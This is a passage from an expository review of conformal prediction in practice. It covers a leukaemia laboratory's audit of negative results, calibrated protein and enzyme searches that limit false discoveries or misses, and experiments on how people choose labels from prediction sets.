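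The new rule also computes a 95% confidence interval after every relevant study and stops the first time the interval excludes the standard. This is another repeated check, so the chance of a wrong conclusion can exceed 5%. Fletcher and Stevenson present the rule as a heuristic and claim no guarantee. A guarantee would require a confidence interval that stays valid at every step, as in the methods that recalibrate a threshold as labels arrive.

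### A leukaemia laboratory that audits its negatives

The Mayo Clinic uses an excluded-pool audit in routine medical work. Its laboratory searches up to a million cells per sample for the few cancer cells that may remain after treatment for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. A neural network first sorts the cells, then a technologist checks and corrects the result. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this workflow cut the average analysis time from 10.5 to 4.2 minutes.

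Technologists can easily check the cells that the network marks as cancerous. Cancer cells that it misses are much harder to find, because they could be in any of the normal groups. The laboratory therefore has experts re-examine 14 random negative cases each month, or 84 of about 444 every six months. The laboratory passes if at most one of the 84 is positive. In the first six months, the experts found one false negative, the most allowed, so the laboratory passed.

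A pass shows, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the reported negatives are correct. If 23 of the 444 were wrong, the sample would have less than a 5% chance of containing at most one of them, so a pass limits false negatives to 22 at that confidence level. The limit applies to the network and the technologists together. In the same six months, the technologists caught 13 positive cases that the network had missed.

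The 95% applies to the negatives, not to recall. The two are close here because about half of the 874 cases were positive. With roughly 430 positives found and at most 22 missed, recall is at least about 95%, provided that nearly all the reported positives are real. If only 20 cases had been positive, recall could have been below 50% with the same audit result.

A failed audit would be weaker evidence than a pass. If 9 of the 444 negatives (2%) were wrong, the laboratory would be well within its limit but would fail the audit more than half of the time. This is tolerable because a failure leads to an investigation and does not automatically take the network out of use. The audit treats the experts' judgement as the truth. It covers the past six months, and its result applies to the next six only if the patients, the equipment and the care technologists take stay much the same.

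The false negative in the audit was a case without CD5, a protein that this kind of leukaemia normally carries. So were 5 of the 13 cases that the network missed on its own. Because such patients are a minority, the overall limit of 5% would allow a much higher error rate among them. If the original diagnosis shows which patients have this form, the laboratory could sample their negatives at a higher rate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a formula that combines the separate samples into one valid bound, and each sample also gives a bound for its own group.

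## Protein search: choosing candidates for biologists to examine

Biologists often guess what a new protein does by finding known proteins that resemble it. A search model scores every entry in a database for similarity to the new protein, called the query, and the biologists then decide which entries to study further. The scores can be hard to interpret. For example, nearly all scores from Protein-Vec, a neural network for such searches, fall between 0.9995 and 1. Boger, Chithrananda and colleagues (2025), in *Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees*, replaced an arbitrary cut-off on these scores with a calibrated one. The prediction set contains every entry that scores above the cut-off, so lowering the cut-off adds entries, as raising λ does.

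### What counts as a match

Many proteins have several parts, and the Pfam database labels these parts by family. The gene-editing protein Cas9, for example, has five Pfam labels. Boger and colleagues call two proteins an exact match if they have the same set of labels and a partial match if they share at least one.

The calibration queries came from 2,350 proteins added to the public database UniProt after May 2022, and the search covered about 540,000 other entries. Each query-entry pair has a similarity score and a yes/no label for whether the two match. As with the abstracts in systematic reviews, the sample size is the number of queries, not the number of pairs.

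Here the false negative rate (FNR) is the average share of a query's matches that the set leaves out, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the average share of returned entries that are not matches. Boger and colleagues use conformal risk control to limit the FNR in expectation, and Learn then Test to limit the FDR with high probability. As printed, their FDR rule picks the lowest cut-off at which the upper bound on the FDR is at most α, without requiring every higher cut-off to pass. The FDR generally fell as the cut-off rose, so omitting this requirement probably made little difference.

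In the study's published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer asked whether so many comparisons needed a correction for multiple testing. Boger and colleagues replied that they did not, because each query gets one set with one guarantee, and that guarantee doesn't hold for all queries simultaneously.

They also estimate the probability that each returned entry is a match. To do this, they fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities and never falls as the score rises. They fit it twice, once treating the new query-entry pair as a match and once as a non-match, which gives a range such as 70–73%. If the data are exchangeable, one of the two probabilities is calibrated, but nobody knows which.

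### How the next step determines which error to limit

Boger and colleagues tested each limit at 10% on exact matches, using 100 random splits of the data. With the limit on the false discovery rate (FDR), the search found only about 25% of the true matches. With the limit on the false negative rate (FNR), it removed 99% of the database on average, which still leaves about 5,400 of 540,000 entries.

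Suppose a query has 100 true matches and these averages apply to it.

| Limit of 10% on | Entries returned | True matches returned |
|---|---|---|
| FDR | 28 | 25 |
| FNR | 5,400 | 90 |

If the next step is a computer check that takes one second per entry, the long list takes 90 minutes, and limiting the FNR makes sense. If the next step is a laboratory assay that costs $200 per entry, the long list costs over $1 million, or $12,000 per true match. The short list costs $5,600, or $224 per true match, so limiting the FDR is the better choice.

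Suppose the laboratory can run exactly 20 assays. In practice, biologists would test the 20 entries with the highest scores, which are the same on both lists, so the choice of limit would affect only what the laboratory can say about the results. If they instead drew 20 entries at random, those from the short list would include about 18 true matches, while those from the long list would usually include none.

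Even the FDR guarantee for the short list doesn't cover its top 20, because the false entries may have the highest scores. The laboratory can instead calibrate the rule "test the top 20" directly. If an average of 6% of the top 20 are false across 1,000 calibration queries, the simple Hoeffding bound limits the rule's FDR to 9.4% with 90% confidence.

With 40 assays available, raising α until the list has 40 entries may not control the FDR, because the level is chosen from the same data that are then tested (Gao, 2026, *Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control*). In a breast cancer data set, a researcher who wants about 50 genes gets none at an FDR level of 5% and nearly 200 at 50%. Gao's method mixes the genes' p-values with artificial ones that represent no effect. It chooses the level without using information about which values are artificial, then tests the genes at that level.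 It returned 64 genes at a level of 24%, compared with 51 genes at 22% when the level was chosen directly from the tested data, which is invalid. For a protein search, fixing the number of assays before calibration is simpler.

### Unknown genes in a minimal cell

JCVI-Syn3.0 is a bacterium with a synthetic genome that contains little beyond the genes it needs to live and grow. When its makers described it in 2016, nearly 20% of its protein-coding genes had no known function. Boger and colleagues searched UniProt for matches to the proteins these genes encode, limiting the FDR to 10%. For 39.6% of these proteins (roughly 34), at least one entry scored above the cut-off for an exact match.

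Boger and colleagues did not test the predicted functions of these genes in a laboratory, and a peer reviewer noted that the true functions were unknown. The 39.6% is the share of proteins for which the search returned a result, whether or not it was correct. The researchers also aligned the predicted structure of one protein with a known DNA- or RNA-cutting enzyme, but this evidence is also computational. Together, the evidence is weaker than Boger's statement that "now we know their function" suggests. Murdock quotes the statement in *Breakthrough Method Enables Rapid Discovery of New Useful Proteins*, an article from the researchers' institute.

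Empty sets also weaken the 10% limit on average error. They contain no false entries, so they usually count as zero error. If 60.4% of the sets are empty, the other 39.6% can have an average error of 0.1/0.396, or about 25%, without exceeding the limit.

The effect can be much larger. *GoCo* (Wang, Shao and Liu, 2026) calibrated software that assigns functions to genes, with a 10% limit on the average share of unsupported functions per gene. In the first data set, this average was 9.6%, but at most about 12% of the genes received any function, so the average among those genes must have been about 80% or more. Some of these functions may be real, because "unsupported" only means absent from a reference database. A laboratory that wants to know how many of its assays will fail needs the error rate among the returned candidates, which this guarantee doesn't limit.

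### Annotating enzymes with few false leads

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. An Enzyme Commission (EC) number describes the reaction at four levels, from a broad class to a specific reaction. In *Leveraging conformal prediction to annotate enzyme function space with limited false positives*, Ding, Luo and Luo (2024) predicted these numbers and used Learn then Test to limit the FDR, with δ = 0.1. They limited the FDR because every false prediction may lead to a wasted experiment. Their method counts empty prediction sets as zero error.

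The hardest test proteins, which shared less than 30% of their sequence with any training protein, had 777 correct EC numbers in total. At α = 0.1, the method found 180 of these (23%) with a precision just above 90%. At α = 0.5, it found about 70% with a precision of 60%. By a rough calculation, the looser limit adds about one false prediction for every additional correct one, which may be acceptable if the assay is cheap.

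The measured FDR in this group was 3% at α = 0.1, partly because the method returned nothing for many proteins. When the method returns no four-level answer, Ding and colleagues let a second model predict just the first three levels. With α = 0.2 for both models, this raised the share of hard proteins with at least one correct prediction from about 40% to 60%. However, the combined system's error on any protein is at most the sum of the two models' errors, so the two guarantees limit its FDR to 40% rather than 20%.

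For CLEAN, an existing enzyme model, Boger and colleagues used a loss based on the first level at which a returned EC number is wrong. The loss is 1 if only the last level is wrong and 4 if the broad class is wrong, and the worst number in the set determines the set's loss. Limiting the average loss to 1 means that the set includes a number from the wrong class at most 25% of the time. Boger and colleagues also tested a separate model on a larger set of enzymes and measured average losses of 0.98 and 1.98 at targets of 1 and 2.

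They compared the calibrated cut-off with CLEAN's two selection rules on recently added enzymes, using 300 for calibration and 92 for testing. Recall was 63.7%, compared with 52.0% for the better of CLEAN's rules, and precision was 56.8%, compared with 53.3%. They then calibrated on 380 of the recently added enzymes, relaxed the target from 1 to 1.5, and tested the cut-off on 149 enzymes that databases had often mislabelled. Compared with CLEAN's better rule, recall was higher (49.3% and 47.7%), precision was lower (56.0% and 59.3%), and the F1 score, which combines the two, was almost the same (49.6% and 49.5%). This is weak evidence that the advantage carries over to harder enzymes.

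The calibrated cut-off also returned no EC number for an antibody fragment, which is not an enzyme, whereas both of CLEAN's rules returned at least one. This is useful, but the guarantee doesn't cover such queries because the calibration set contained only enzymes.

All these comparisons used known labels. *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning-Assisted Enzyme Engineering* describes a laboratory test in which CLEAN identified all four levels of the EC number with 87% accuracy for a little-studied group of enzymes. That test did not evaluate the calibrated cut-off.

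### A filter that missed 18% instead of 1%

DALI, a program that compares proteins' three-dimensional structures, can find distant relatives that other searches miss, but it is slow. DALI took about a day on ten processor threads to compare 73 queries with 2.3 million predicted structures, while Protein-Vec took about 30 seconds on one thread. Boger and colleagues therefore used Protein-Vec to discard unlikely entries before running DALI. A false candidate at this stage only adds computing time, so they chose to limit the false negative rate (FNR), with a target of 1%.

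The filter missed 18% of DALI's strong hits on average, and 71% for the worst query. It also kept 68.5% of the database, so it would save less than a third of the computing time. A random selection of the same size would have included about 68.5% of the strong hits, compared with about 82% for the filter.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Boger and colleagues calibrated the cut-off on a different task. They set it using protein families from a curated database, then applied it to DALI's hits among predicted structures. They suggest calibrating on DALI scores instead. A 1% target requires at least 99 calibration queries, which would take about a day and a half at the same speed. Several hundred would be better, and the laboratory could reuse the results for later searches of the same kind.

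### Proteins unlike those already annotated

Biologists most need help with proteins that don't resemble any known ones, but calibration requires proteins whose functions are known. To check exchangeability, Boger and colleagues split their UniProt proteins by date into an earlier group of 870 and a later group of 994. The two groups had nearly the same loss distributions, which is good evidence that the cut-off works for newly annotated proteins. But every protein in the later group already had labels, so the check doesn't cover proteins that nobody has managed to annotate.

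Unannotated proteins can be very different from the annotated proteins used for calibration. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, studied 56 proteins from the minimal cell that still had no known function after earlier work. About 61% had no recognisable conserved part, compared with 11% of all the cell's proteins. Proteins without Pfam labels could not serve as calibration queries for Pfam matches, so the calibration set probably contained few proteins like these. Reweighting the calibration data can't fix this if no calibration protein resembles the query.

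The FNR and FDR limits would probably fail in different ways. If a query's true relatives are distant, they may all score below the cut-off, and the search then misses far more than the FNR target allows. An empty set doesn't raise the FDR, which rises when the search returns proteins that look similar to the query but have a different function. Ding and colleagues found that their FDR limit held for proteins with little similarity to the training data. This is encouraging, but those proteins also had known functions, and the method found less than a quarter of the correct EC numbers at α = 0.1.

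de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked another model's predictions for 453 *E. coli* proteins listed as unknown. They judged 136 of the predictions correct but not new, and most of these were already in the model's training data. They concluded that current models mostly fail to make novel predictions. Some errors were easy for an expert to recognise, for instance because *E. coli* lacks the predicted function or another of its proteins is known to perform it. A biologist can make such checks before paying for an assay.

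A laboratory could also measure the error on unknown proteins directly, by testing a random sample of the candidates returned for them. If all of 22 independently drawn candidates proved correct, the exact binomial bound would show with 90% confidence that at most 10% of the returned candidates are false. Checking each candidate may take a long time because, as de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues point out, a protein that can take part in a reaction doesn't necessarily perform that function in the cell.

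## People choosing a label from a set: what the experiments found

A biologist with a list of candidate proteins can test several of them, but a person identifying a plant species or an object in a photograph has to choose one answer. The guarantee then covers only part of the process, because the person still has to pick the right label from the set.

Suppose the sets have 95% coverage, and people who must choose from them pick the right label 80% of the time when it is there. They are then right in 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of cases. If people may also answer from outside the set, a second term is needed:

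accuracy = P(label in set) × P(right answer, if label in set) + P(label not in set) × P(right answer, if label not in set)

Calibration controls how often the set contains the correct label. With 95% coverage, the set misses the correct label in 5% of cases, so those cases can add at most five percentage points to people's accuracy. Their accuracy therefore depends mostly on how often they pick the correct label when the set contains it.

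### Experts and guessers

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, model two extreme users of a plant identification app. An expert always recognises the right species if the set contains it, so the expert's accuracy equals the coverage. A guesser picks a species from the set at random, so when a set of four species contains the right one, the guesser picks it a quarter of the time. Most people are somewhere in between. The table compares two kinds of sets for three users.

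| User | 95% coverage, four labels per set | 90% coverage, two labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| Always recognises the right label | 95% | 90% |
| Recognises it 60% of the time, otherwise guesses | 66.5% | 72% |
| Always guesses | 24% | 45% |

The sets with higher coverage raise accuracy only for people who recognise the right label more than 81% of the time, and lower it for everyone else.

On photographs of 1,081 plant species, some of them rare, ordinary conformal sets with 90% coverage contained 1.57 species on average, but coverage was below 50% for 421 species. Setting a separate threshold for each species solved that problem but raised the average set size to 780. The model of an expert does not account for the effort of checking candidates. At five seconds per species, checking 780 would take over an hour.

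Ding and colleagues propose ranking species by their estimated probability divided by how common they are. A rare species with a probability of 5% can then enter the set before a common one with 60%. The sets averaged 2.57 species, and 180 species had coverage below 50%. In simulations, which involved no real people, these sets worked well for both experts and guessers, while the sets of 780 species worked well only for users who were mostly experts.

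### Small sets compared with lists of three

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered study of how people choose labels. They recruited 450 members of the public online for three tasks. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decided what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a company or a body of water. Each task had 10 or 20 possible labels.

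For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw conformal sets. Cresswell and colleagues calibrated the sets to the same coverage as the lists of three and told participants the coverage. Neither display included the model's ranking or probabilities. After 20 practice examples, participants labeled 50 or 100 more and saw the correct label after each one.

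| Task | Coverage of the sets | Labels per set | Effect size compared with no help | Effect size compared with lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 91.8% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98.2% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The effect size is the difference between the mean accuracies of two groups, divided by the standard deviation among participants. With an effect size of 0.5, the average person with conformal sets does better than about 69% of people with lists of three. All the differences in the table were statistically significant. In the talk *Conformal Prediction*, Cresswell (2025) called the differences between the groups "large". By the usual convention, the advantage of conformal sets over no help was large, but their advantage over lists of three was medium.

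When labeling emotions, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with lists of three. The sets contained the right emotion 91.8% of the time, so people chose it at most 64% of the time when it was there. The lists contained the right emotion slightly more often than the sets did, so the sets probably helped by making the choice easier.

Choices were easiest when the set had only one label. Such a set also shows which label the model scored highest, which an unranked list of three doesn't. A ranked list might therefore have narrowed the gap, but the trial didn't include one.

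Two follow-up experiments support the view that set size matters. When Cresswell and colleagues enlarged the emotion sets from 2.49 to 2.77 labels on average at the same target coverage, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. This difference could be due to chance, but people were about equally accurate on sets of a given size in both versions, and the version with larger sets had fewer single-label sets, which would explain the fall. In the object task, replacing a weak model with a better one helped people shown conformal sets much more than people shown lists of three, because the better model produced more single-label sets.

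The sets did not consistently save time. People with sets were clearly faster than the other two groups only on the names task. On the emotions task, people without help were fastest on average, though the differences were not significant.

Participants chose a label from the conformal set 92–99% of the time, close to the stated coverage in every task. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying set sizes may help people judge when to trust a set. But matching the overall rate is not enough, because rejecting a set helps only when it lacks the right label. Someone who rejected 8% of the sets at random would mostly reject sets that contain it.

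On two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than the people it assisted. Its first answer was right for 67.2% of emotions and 91.1% of names, more than people achieved with either display. It was right for 83.3% of objects, but all three groups of people did better.

Hullman and colleagues give a reason to expect the model to outperform people who know nothing that it doesn't. A doctor who has spoken to the patient may know something more, but participants in these tasks had only the photograph or text. The models from the trial are now old, and people could probably add even less to the predictions of current ones. If a better model's first answer is right 97% of the time, sets containing only that answer already exceed 95% coverage, so sets at that level need not offer any alternatives.

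### A thousand labels and distorted photographs

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with much larger sets. The 600 participants labeled ImageNet photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter of them had no help, and the others saw the model's top guess, its top ten guesses, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. The top guess and the top ten came with the model's probabilities, while the conformal sets listed labels in order of the model's confidence without showing probabilities. Everyone could search the full list of labels.

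Each person labelled 16 photographs. Twelve had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost, which made them unlike the calibration images. Half of the photographs were easy for the model and half were hard. Zhang and colleagues also balanced smaller and larger sets within each kind. The table shows the accuracies that they report in detail.

| Photographs | Labels per set | No help | Top guess | Top ten | Conformal set |
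|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, smaller sets | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Undistorted, hard, larger sets | 51 | – | – | – | 52.8% |
| Distorted, easy | 5 or 28 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy photographs, people did no better with the prediction sets than with the top guess or the top ten, and sometimes did worse. All three displays contained the right label for every easy distorted photograph, so the gap of ten percentage points between the top guess and the sets came entirely from how people chose. On hard undistorted photographs, people with smaller sets did best, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

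The sets helped most on hard, distorted photographs for which the sets were smaller, nearly doubling people's accuracy compared with no help. The right label was in the set for 90% of these photographs and in the top ten for 60%, and the top guess was always wrong. People picked the right label at most half the time when it was in the set, so the sets did better than the top ten because they contained the right label more often, rather than because they made the choice easier.

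With 91 labels per set, people did about as well as without help. The top ten labels included the right one for only 20% of these photographs, and people who saw them were right 30% of the time, compared with 52% without help. These people must have accepted wrong suggestions for many photographs that they could have labelled correctly on their own.

Each row for hard photographs is based on only ten images, so the exact differences may not carry over to other images. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover the distorted photographs. The sets for the selected distorted photographs had good coverage, but Zhang and colleagues found that coverage was typically about 80% for distorted photographs.

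Over all 16 photographs, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top guess, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets. These averages depend on the unusual mix of photographs. Participants didn't seem to notice which display was more useful. They earned a bonus for each right answer, and each display raised the average bonus by somewhat less than a dollar. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants what they would pay to use their display again, the average answer was between $1.70 and $1.84 for each of the three displays.

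### Why the two trials differ

The sets in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues had about two labels. Those in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues averaged about 20 labels for undistorted photographs and nearly 40 for distorted ones, partly because the researchers deliberately balanced smaller and larger sets. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, 56% of the sets had at most one label, but the balancing made these sets, which are the easiest to use, less common in the experiment.

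The studies also compared conformal sets with different alternatives. Cresswell and colleagues used unranked lists of equal coverage, which tests whether it helps to vary the number of labels. Zhang and colleagues used displays that included probabilities, which tests whether sets improve on what a designer might otherwise show. Conformal sets can do well in the first comparison and poorly in the second without contradiction.

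Practice may have mattered too. Cresswell and colleagues gave people at least 70 examples, including practice ones, and showed them the correct answer after each. In the other experiment, people labelled only 16 photographs, so they had less chance to learn when to trust the model.

Together, the trials support small sets over unranked lists of the same coverage. They don't show that a set is better than a single answer with a reliable probability. Large sets seem worth showing only when the model's first few guesses are poor, and even then people may do as well without them.

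### What a set leaves out

Hullman and colleagues object that the best way to use a conformal set is undefined. A user who knows the probability of each condition and how bad each mistake would be can calculate the best decision. A conformal set doesn't provide those probabilities, so users have to find their own way of choosing.

Suppose a model's set contains every skin condition with a probability of at least 5%. One patient has a 6% probability of melanoma and another has a 60% probability, and eczema accounts for the rest. Both patients get the same set, eczema and melanoma. If missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as doing any biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile when the probability of melanoma is above 10%. A doctor who saw the probabilities would order a biopsy only for the second patient, but could not tell the two patients apart from the sets alone.

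People use sets in different ways. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about 39% of participants given sets said they looked at the suggestions first and then judged them, while about 23% said they formed their own opinion first and then checked whether the set contained it. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous.

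People who check their own opinion against a set can become falsely confident. Suppose a person gives three conditions probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a set with 95% coverage contains only the second and third. The person might split 95% between those two in the same 2:1 ratio as before, giving the three conditions probabilities of 5%, 63% and 32%. But the 95% doesn't apply to this particular set, which may be far less reliable, especially if the person had good reasons to favour the first condition.

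A model's probabilities are often wrong, and correcting them for many labels at once can take an impractical amount of data. Even accurate probabilities leave out information that only the doctor has. Hullman and colleagues also acknowledge that people may not use probabilities ideally. The objection to prediction sets is therefore strongest when a set is shown alone. A designer can add a ranking or probabilities without affecting the coverage guarantee, but the guarantee does not make those probabilities accurate.

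### A rule for cautious users

Hullman and colleagues describe a rule from Kiyani and colleagues (2025) for a user who knows only the set and its coverage, and who wants a limit on the loss that holds with high probability. For each possible action, the user finds the largest loss over the conditions in the set, then takes the action whose largest loss is smallest.

With eczema and melanoma in the set, the worst loss is 1 for a biopsy and 10 for sending the patient home with a cream. The cautious user therefore orders a biopsy. If the set contains the true condition, the loss can't exceed the worst loss the user calculated. With 95% coverage, this limit holds in at least 95% of cases. Kiyani and colleagues prove that for any α up to 1/2, this cautious strategy is the best one against the worst population consistent with the coverage guarantee.

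The rule leads to a higher average loss when the feared condition is unlikely. For 100 patients who each have a 6% probability of melanoma, biopsying all of them gives a total loss of 100, whereas biopsying none gives an expected total loss of 60. A doctor might still accept the extra loss to avoid missing melanomas. But large sets usually include a dangerous condition, so with them the rule leads to the most defensive action for almost every patient.

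*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites decision theory to support using sets in high-stakes collaboration. The two trials can't test this argument because they counted every wrong label as equally bad. If a set has two or more labels, each choice then has the same worst-case loss, so the rule of minimizing that loss doesn't favor any of them. A useful test would need some mistakes to be worse than others, as in medicine.

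Ordinary coverage also treats every omission alike, so the 5% of cases whose sets may omit the correct label could include many melanomas. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) builds sets and clinical actions that target severe errors. Its method could certify an overall limit of 5% for COVID-19 images and skin images. It could not certify 1% for any of the three image collections, because each had too few severe cases to support that limit, even if the test had found no errors. By the exact binomial bound, certifying even one 1% limit with 90% confidence requires at least 230 severe cases with no errors.

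### When sets help some groups more than others

In the object task, Cresswell and colleagues noticed that sets tended to lower people's accuracy on the kinds of objects the model recognised poorly. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) then ran a preregistered trial to test whether sets also help participants more in judging some groups of people than others. The 600 participants judged the occupations of people in photographs or biographies, or the emotions of people in voice recordings.

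The trial compared a single threshold for everyone with separate thresholds that give each group about the same coverage, both with a 90% target. The table shows the odds ratios for a correct answer compared with no help. If people are right 60% of the time without help, an odds ratio of 1.37 corresponds to being right about 67% of the time, and 0.91 to about 58%.

| Group | Single threshold | Separate thresholds |
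|---|---|---|
| Photographs: younger people | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs: middle age group | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs: older people | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs: age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies: women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies: men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices: women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices: men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Separate thresholds widened the gap between groups in all three tasks. Equal coverage requires larger sets for groups on which the model performs poorly and allows smaller sets for the others, so people had the hardest choices for the groups with the weakest model performance. For the photographs, separate thresholds reduced the largest difference in coverage from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points but raised the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels.

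The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The apparent harm to older people was not statistically significant, and Cresswell and colleagues report the gaps between groups only as descriptive statistics.

They recommend equal set sizes instead of equal coverage, because differences in set size were associated with unequal benefits. This advice needs more testing, since no group of participants received sets designed to have equal sizes. A third kind of set in the trial, tuned to a fixed average size over all cases, had almost the same average size for men's and women's biographies. Yet the odds ratios were 1.91 for women and 1.42 for men, as unequal as with separate thresholds.

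The finding also depends on the person having to choose one label. In the cancer triage example, a larger set only sent the patient to a reviewer, so separate thresholds could protect the patients at risk. When someone must choose one label, the extra labels can cancel the benefit of including the right one.

### Trained experts and hidden predictions

The participants in these trials were members of the public, and a trained expert may be much better at picking the right label from a long set. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use conformal sets to decide which of several experts' answers to combine for each image. Their method improved accuracy in a simulation that used labels people had already given, so the result can't show how seeing a set would change an expert's judgement.

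Since large sets sometimes give no benefit, a system could show a set only when it is likely to help. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) develops a method that learns when to show the set and tests it on responses from an earlier experiment, in which people labelled images with and without sets. Reusing these responses avoids the need for a new experiment, but it assumes that people behave the same way when they know that the system sometimes hides its suggestions.

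*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this assumption. In its experiment, clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease without AI, with all of the AI's predictions, or with only some of them. The researchers knew the true diagnoses and withheld the predictions that were wrong, which no real system could do so reliably. Withholding them reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall but increased false negatives. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, a system that hides its large sets could cause the same mistake, and designers would have to test how clinicians respond to hidden sets as well as visible ones.

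## When the set removes an answer the person had right

Some systems require people to choose from the set. If the set lacks the right label, they will be wrong, even if they would have answered correctly alone. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose such a system in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*. People who can ignore the set have to judge when to trust it, and earlier research had found no reliable way to help them do this well. Requiring people to choose from the set lets the designer control both how often the right label is missing and how many labels they choose from.

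### Tuning the sets for the person's accuracy

When people must choose from the set, their accuracy is the coverage multiplied by how often they pick the right label when the set includes it. Smaller sets lower the coverage but usually make the right label easier to pick. The coverage that gives the highest accuracy can therefore be lower than a cautious designer would choose, as in this invented example.

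| Coverage | Labels per set | Right choice when the label is in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 80% | 79% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 90% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 96% | 86.4% |
| 80% | 1 | 100% | 80% |

The sets with the highest coverage give the lowest accuracy here, because people make more errors choosing among five labels than the extra coverage prevents. In the last row, people only confirm the model's answer, so their accuracy equals the model's.

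A calibration set of n cases allows only n different thresholds, so Straitouri and colleagues try them all. For each one, they estimate how accurate people would be on a separate set of labelled cases, using a record of how often people working alone confuse one label with another. Suppose that people shown a cat answer "cat" 70% of the time, "dog" 20% and "deer" 6%. They assume that removing some labels doesn't change the ratios between the rest. People would then pick cat with probability 0.70/0.90, or 78%, from a set of cat and dog, and with probability 0.70/0.76, or 92%, from a set of cat and deer.

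The ordinary coverage guarantee doesn't apply to a level chosen from the same calibration data, so the method relies on a confidence bound for accuracy instead. If the model of people's choices is right, the bound for 1,200 cases guarantees with 90% confidence only that accuracy is within about 12.5 percentage points of the best level's. In simulations, the chosen level came much closer than that to the best one. More skilled people did best with larger sets, since they lose less accuracy when they have more labels to choose from.

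In a simulation with ten categories of photographs, the simulated person was right 94.7% of the time alone, 97–98% with lists of a fixed length, and about 99% with the sets. The three classifiers were right 93–96% of the time. The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit, because the simulated person's errors depended only on the true label, whereas real people tend to make errors on the same unclear photographs as the model.

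### Strict and lenient sets

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested forced choice with 2,751 participants recruited online, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photographs in 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. The researchers set aside 120 photographs for calibration and collected answers for every set that any threshold could produce. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and pick any label outside the set.

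People were more accurate with the strict version than with the lenient one at every competitive coverage level. The lenient version lets people answer correctly when the set lacks the right label, but they did so less often than they answered wrongly when the set contained it. This comparison doesn't fully explain the result, because people would have made some of those errors with the strict version too.

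The strict version's advantage may also depend on how accurate the people are compared with the classifier. The classifier here was almost nine percentage points more accurate, so overruling people was likely to remove more errors than right answers. Overruling a doctor who has more information about the patient than the model has could do more damage. The study covered one task and included no domain experts, so it can't show whether this is true. Straitouri and colleagues say that experts should still be able to switch such a system off in extreme circumstances.

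### Is a smaller set always easier?

The case for smaller sets assumes that people are at least as likely to pick the right label from a smaller set, if it contains that label. This assumption, called interventional monotonicity, concerns average success rates, so an experiment can test it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez grouped the photographs by difficulty and the participants by skill. People did better with smaller sets except on easy photographs, where they were nearly always right anyway. They had too few answers to test the assumption for each photograph separately.

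Counterfactual monotonicity is a stronger assumption about individual answers, that anyone who picks the right label from a large set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contains it. This is true if people rank all the labels and pick the highest-ranked one in the set. It can be false for someone who guesses. A guesser is right 1 time in 16 when choosing from all 16 labels and 1 time in 2 when choosing from two that include the right one, so smaller sets help on average. But if the guesses are independent, half of the guesses that were right with all 16 labels would have been wrong with those two.

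No experiment can test the stronger assumption directly, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez still use it to search for the best threshold with fewer answers. If someone chooses correctly from a set, their method also counts every smaller set that contains the correct label as a success. If someone chooses wrongly from a set that contains the correct label, it also counts every larger set as a failure. Each answer settles about half of the remaining thresholds, so scoring 120 thresholds takes about seven answers instead of 120.

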